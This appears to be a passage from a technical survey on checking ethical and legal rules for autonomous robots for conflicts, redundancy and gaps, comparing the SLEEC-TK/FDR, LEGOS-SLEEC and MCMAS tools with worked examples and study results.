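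A rule can also have a fallback for a missed deadline. If the warning rule ended with `otherwise GoHome`, a drone with a broken loudspeaker would fly home after two seconds. Every ban needs a time limit, because without one it would disable the action permanently.

Suppose the operator starts the camera on a cool day with nobody nearby, so the alarm sounds. A minute later, someone has walked up and the operator starts the camera again. The camera rule now requires the drone to go home, but the stay-away rule forbids this for another four minutes.

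Whether this is a conflict depends on when the drone has to go home, since the camera rule gives no time limit. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe the warning rule as a more specific version of one without a limit, which suggests that a response without a limit may come at any time. The drone could then wait four minutes and obey both rules. Feng and colleagues leave out the limit when it is zero, so in their version a rule without a limit requires an immediate response, and the rules conflict. Tools that use these two interpretations would give different verdicts on the same rules.

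### Comparing rules in pairs

The pairwise check uses tock-CSP, a notation for processes that run side by side. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (2024), by Getir Yaman, Ribeiro, Burholt and colleagues, presents SLEEC-TK, which automatically translates the rules into tock-CSP and passes the result to the model checker FDR.

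Each rule becomes a process that waits for its trigger and then restricts what may happen next. An event called `tock` marks each unit of time. Suppose one rule requires a call for help within two minutes and another forbids it for the same two minutes. When the deadline arrives, the first process blocks the next `tock` until the robot calls, and the second blocks the call. Nothing more can happen, so FDR reports a deadlock.

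Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, give an example of what a user then sees. One rule requires a call for support within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids it for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The counterexample is:

`<DetectUserFallen, emergencyLevel.E1, emergencyLevel.E1, tock, ..., tock>`

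In the trace, the user falls, the level appears twice (presumably because each rule reads it), and time passes until the trace ends. The call never appears, although it is the only point on which the rules conflict. A lawyer or an ethicist would have trouble finding the contradiction from this trace.

The same method finds redundant rules, which the agent obeys automatically if it obeys another rule. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP mainly because it can also be used to check a model of the agent against the rules, as with the care robot that finished fetching ingredients before calling for help. They argue that first-order logic would have been suitable for checking the rules but not for checking the agent with a model checker. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives a tutorial that follows a dressing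 robot through the whole process, from collecting the rules to checking the design.

Comparing pairs can miss a contradiction that needs three rules. Feng and colleagues use these rules, among others, for a robot that opens curtains:

- signal rule: `when OpenCurtainRequest then SignalOpenCurtain unless underDressed`
- opening rule: `when SignalOpenCurtain then OpenCurtain within 20 minutes`
- closing rule: `when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes`

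If a dressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, it can obey any two of these rules but not all three. The first two together require it to open the curtains within 20 minutes, and the third forbids opening them for 40 minutes.

### Checking the whole set at once

Feng and colleagues therefore translate all the rules into one logical formula. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, treats every event as an object with a time attached. In simplified notation, the earlier rule about opening the curtains within 30 minutes of a request becomes:

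`∀ request r: ¬underDressed at r.time ⇒ ∃ opening o: r.time ≤ o.time ≤ r.time + 30`

In words, for every request from a dressed user there is an opening of the curtains no more than 30 minutes later. A solver then looks for a set of events and measure values that makes the formula true. Such a set describes a run that obeys the rules. By adding further conditions to the formula, the tool can test for five kinds of fault:

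| Fault | What the solver looks for | There is a fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict: the agent can't obey the rules once this rule is triggered | a run that triggers the rule and obeys all rules | no such run exists |
| Situational conflict: the same, but only in some situations | a situation in which other rules block the response the rule requires | such a situation exists |
| Redundancy: the other rules already imply this one | a run that breaks the rule and obeys all the others | no such run exists |
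| Over-restrictiveness: the rules rule out something the system is for | a run that does what is wanted and obeys all rules | no such run exists |
| Insufficiency: the rules allow something harmful | a run that does the harmful thing and obeys all rules | such a run exists |

The signal rule for the curtains has a vacuous conflict because no run in which a dressed user makes a request obeys all three rules. The last two tests require people to describe what the system must be able to do and what it must never do. An empty rule set passes any search for contradictions, but it fails the insufficiency test once someone specifies a possible harm.

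Situational conflicts are the hardest to find, because the solver has to show that a situation exists from which *every* continuation breaks some rule. As a shortcut, Feng and colleagues compare the time window in which an action must happen with the windows in which it is banned. If the bans cover all the time left for the action, it is blocked.

In one example, the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of a call for support. A second rule, invented for the purpose, forbids opening them for 30 minutes after a dressed user's request. If the call comes at minute 1 and the request at minute 11, the ban lasts until the deadline at minute 41, so the robot can't obey both rules. If the request came at minute 10, the ban would end at minute 40, leaving one minute to open the curtains. The robot could also have avoided the conflict by opening the curtains before the request, but the check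 takes the past as given, so it reports such conflicts anyway.

Every conflict this shortcut finds is real according to the formal meaning of the rules, but the shortcut misses what Feng and colleagues call transitive conflicts, in which no response is blocked at the moment the rule is triggered.

The tool can also show why no run satisfies the formula. In such cases the solver produces a proof, and the tool traces the last steps of this proof back to the words of the rules. Suppose one rule requires B within 10 minutes of A, and another requires B within 20 minutes of A if a condition P is true. The second rule is redundant, and the proof of this uses the trigger A and the two deadlines but not P, so the tool highlights the deadlines and leaves P unmarked. Unlike the minimal cores described earlier, which contain whole rules, this method shows which parts of each rule matter.

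LEGOS-SLEEC itself had errors. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) describes a new translation of SLEEC rules for another solver, cvc5. The two solvers sometimes disagreed, which exposed a few bugs that could make the original translation give wrong answers. One of them confused variables that had the same name. Both the SLEEC tool and cvc5 were then corrected over several rounds. Running the same rules through two independent tools is a good precaution for anyone who relies on a verdict.

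### Results for nine rule sets

The care robot was already deployed, and the other eight systems were designs or prototypes. For each system, one or two technical experts worked with one to four people from other fields to write the rules. They then sorted the reported faults into real and spurious ones in a single session with the tool's developers. In the table, a "harm" is an undesirable behaviour that the rules fail to prevent.

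| System | Rules | Exceptions | Conflicts | Redundant rules | Harms accepted | Harms rejected | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot (ALMI) | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30.0 |
| Forest protection (ASPEN) | 15 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 25.3 |
| Cars giving way to emergency vehicles (AutoCar) | 19 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 27.7 |
| Health sensors (BSN) | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Dressing robot (DressAssist) | 31 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20.3 |
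| Factory robot (CSI-Cobot) | 20 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 25.3 |
| Emergency-room triage (DAISY) | 26 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 30.4 |
| Data-processing agreements (DPA) | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Driver attention (SafeSCAD) | 28 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 42.4 |
| Total | 233 | 111 | 20 | 8 | 38 | 6 | 268.8 |

All 20 conflicts are situational. The tool found no rule that always leads to a contradiction, probably because the authors would have noticed such a rule in their own review. Each conflict involves two or three rules and arises only when two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures have particular values. The care robot's 39 rules form 741 pairs and 9,139 groups of three, so even a careful reader could miss a conflict.

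The two systems for road vehicles account for 12 of the 20 conflicts but only a fifth of the rules. Nine rule sets are too few to conclude that traffic rules are especially prone to conflict. The number of exceptions is also a poor predictor of conflicts. The dressing robot's rules have 39 exceptions and one conflict, while the driver-attention rules have three exceptions and eight conflicts.

The driver-attention rules were also the only ones that were too restrictive, as they prevented the system from achieving two of its main purposes.

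The experts accepted every conflict and redundancy but rejected six of the 44 harms, and they traced those six rejections to descriptions that were too general. Some harms took long discussions, such as whether it is bad if patients can disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. A solver can show that the rules allow this but cannot determine whether they should.

The acceptance rate deserves some caution because the people who judged the results had written the rules and were co-authors of the study, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the co-authors who developed the tool. The number of conflicts is probably lower than in a first draft, since the authors had already reviewed the rules by hand. They said afterwards that they would rather have skipped this review and used the tool straight away, which would have saved them at least ten hours.

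The study's abstract gives 62 faults, but the rows of its results table add up to 68, and a later paper on the tool gives 40 for 233 rules. The figures for each kind of fault are therefore more informative than any total.

Most repairs made the rule sets longer, partly because more than half of the accepted faults were harms that no rule prevented. Of the changes to rules, 60 percent added a rule, 23 percent refined one, 10 percent deleted one and 7 percent merged several. One fault in the driver-attention rules was too complex to repair in the session.

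*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends repairing vacuous conflicts first, because any situation that triggers a rule with a vacuous conflict also shows up as a situational conflict. Redundant rules come last, because they do the least damage and removing a conflict can change which rules are redundant.

### Making the reports readable

For a situational conflict, LEGOS-SLEEC reports the situation, the blocked response and the rules responsible. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that monitors patients' vital signs outdoors. While outdoor monitoring is running, a new consent profile takes effect that allows only partial tracking. One rule then forbids the tracking, and another requires the system to continue what it has started. The report includes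 both rules, so the designers can trace the conflict to the goals behind them, respecting the patient's consent and monitoring the patient's health.

The first version of the tool also printed the value of every measure at every point in time, and the rule sets had 25 measures on average. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (*LEGOS-SLEEC*, 2025) limited the output to the measures that occur in the triggers and exceptions of the conflicting rules. They also built an editor that completes names and catches typing errors.

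A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tested the new reports. Each resolved one situational conflict with the old version and another with the new one. For the care robot, the old report listed 15 values, of which the participants used three, and the new report listed only those three. All four worked faster with the new version, and the average time fell by 43 percent. Some of the improvement came from the editor rather than the reports. The participants also differed widely in speed. The doctor resolved the care robot's conflict with the old version faster than either of the two people who had the new one.

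The new reports were less helpful for harms that the rules fail to prevent. For these harms, the tool lists the existing rules that mention the same events, as candidates to make stricter. This helped when the list had three rules, but with nine it was hardly better than reading the whole rule set.

For the pairwise check, Kleijwegt and colleagues instead gave a language model FDR's counterexample, the rules, their formal translation and a description of the system. The language model returns the names of the two rules, a scenario in which they clash, the type of error and two suggested repairs.

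Their study had two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, who repaired rule sets with deliberately planted faults. Each group first worked on one system with the language model and then on another without it:

| Task | Language model | Faults repaired | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Forest drone | yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
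| Care robot | no | 2 of 4 | stopped at 25 minutes | 6 |
| Forest drone | no | 2 of 4 | stopped at 25 minutes | 8 |

Practice should have favoured the second task, so the order of the tasks doesn't explain the advantage. But two groups is a very small sample, and planted contradictions may be easier to explain than accidental ones. The study also counted a repair as successful if the checker no longer found a fault, so deleting a rule that protects the user could count as a success. Participants found the suggestions helpful, although some suggested rules had syntax errors.

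Using the language model here is safer than using it to translate rules from ordinary language, because it explains a conflict that FDR has already found, and FDR checks the repaired rules again. A wrong explanation wastes the experts' time but doesn't leave a conflict between two rules undetected.

### How the methods compare

The main differences between MCMAS and the two SLEEC checks concern time, exceptions, the completeness of the search and the diagnosis:

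| | MCMAS | SLEEC-TK with FDR | LEGOS-SLEEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | a counter for each deadline | one `tock` for each unit of time | a number attached to each event |
| Exceptions | the programmer or a compiler writes them into the guards | part of the language | part of the language |
| Search | all rules together, in every reachable state of a finite model | two rules at a time | all rules together, but without transitive conflicts |
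| Diagnosis | a run of states, without the rules | a trace of events for a known pair of rules | the situation, the rules and the clauses that clash |

LEGOS-SLEEC handles long deadlines most easily. If a team changes the unit from minutes to seconds, a five-minute limit becomes 300 steps for a counter in MCMAS and 300 `tock` events in FDR. In LEGOS-SLEEC's logical formula, only the number changes, because the solver processes only the moments when something happens, however far apart they are.

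MCMAS has the most complete search and can find conflicts at the end of a long chain of conclusions. Unlike MCMAS, LEGOS-SLEEC doesn't need anyone to choose starting states, because it lets measures take any combination of values and events occur without a cause, as long as this breaks no rule. This could produce false alarms, such as a conflict that requires a floor to be dry and have a puddle on it, but the experts in the nine studies found none of these among the conflicts.

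For a team that includes lawyers or doctors, the diagnosis probably matters more than these differences. LEGOS-SLEEC gives a clearly better diagnosis because it shows the problem in the words of the rules.

A rule set like the care robot's, with 39 rules, 41 events and 15 measures, is probably not too large for MCMAS to check, since Qu and Veres's artificial chains had up to 352 variables. It is harder to judge whether MCMAS could handle the deadlines, because those chains contain no counters.
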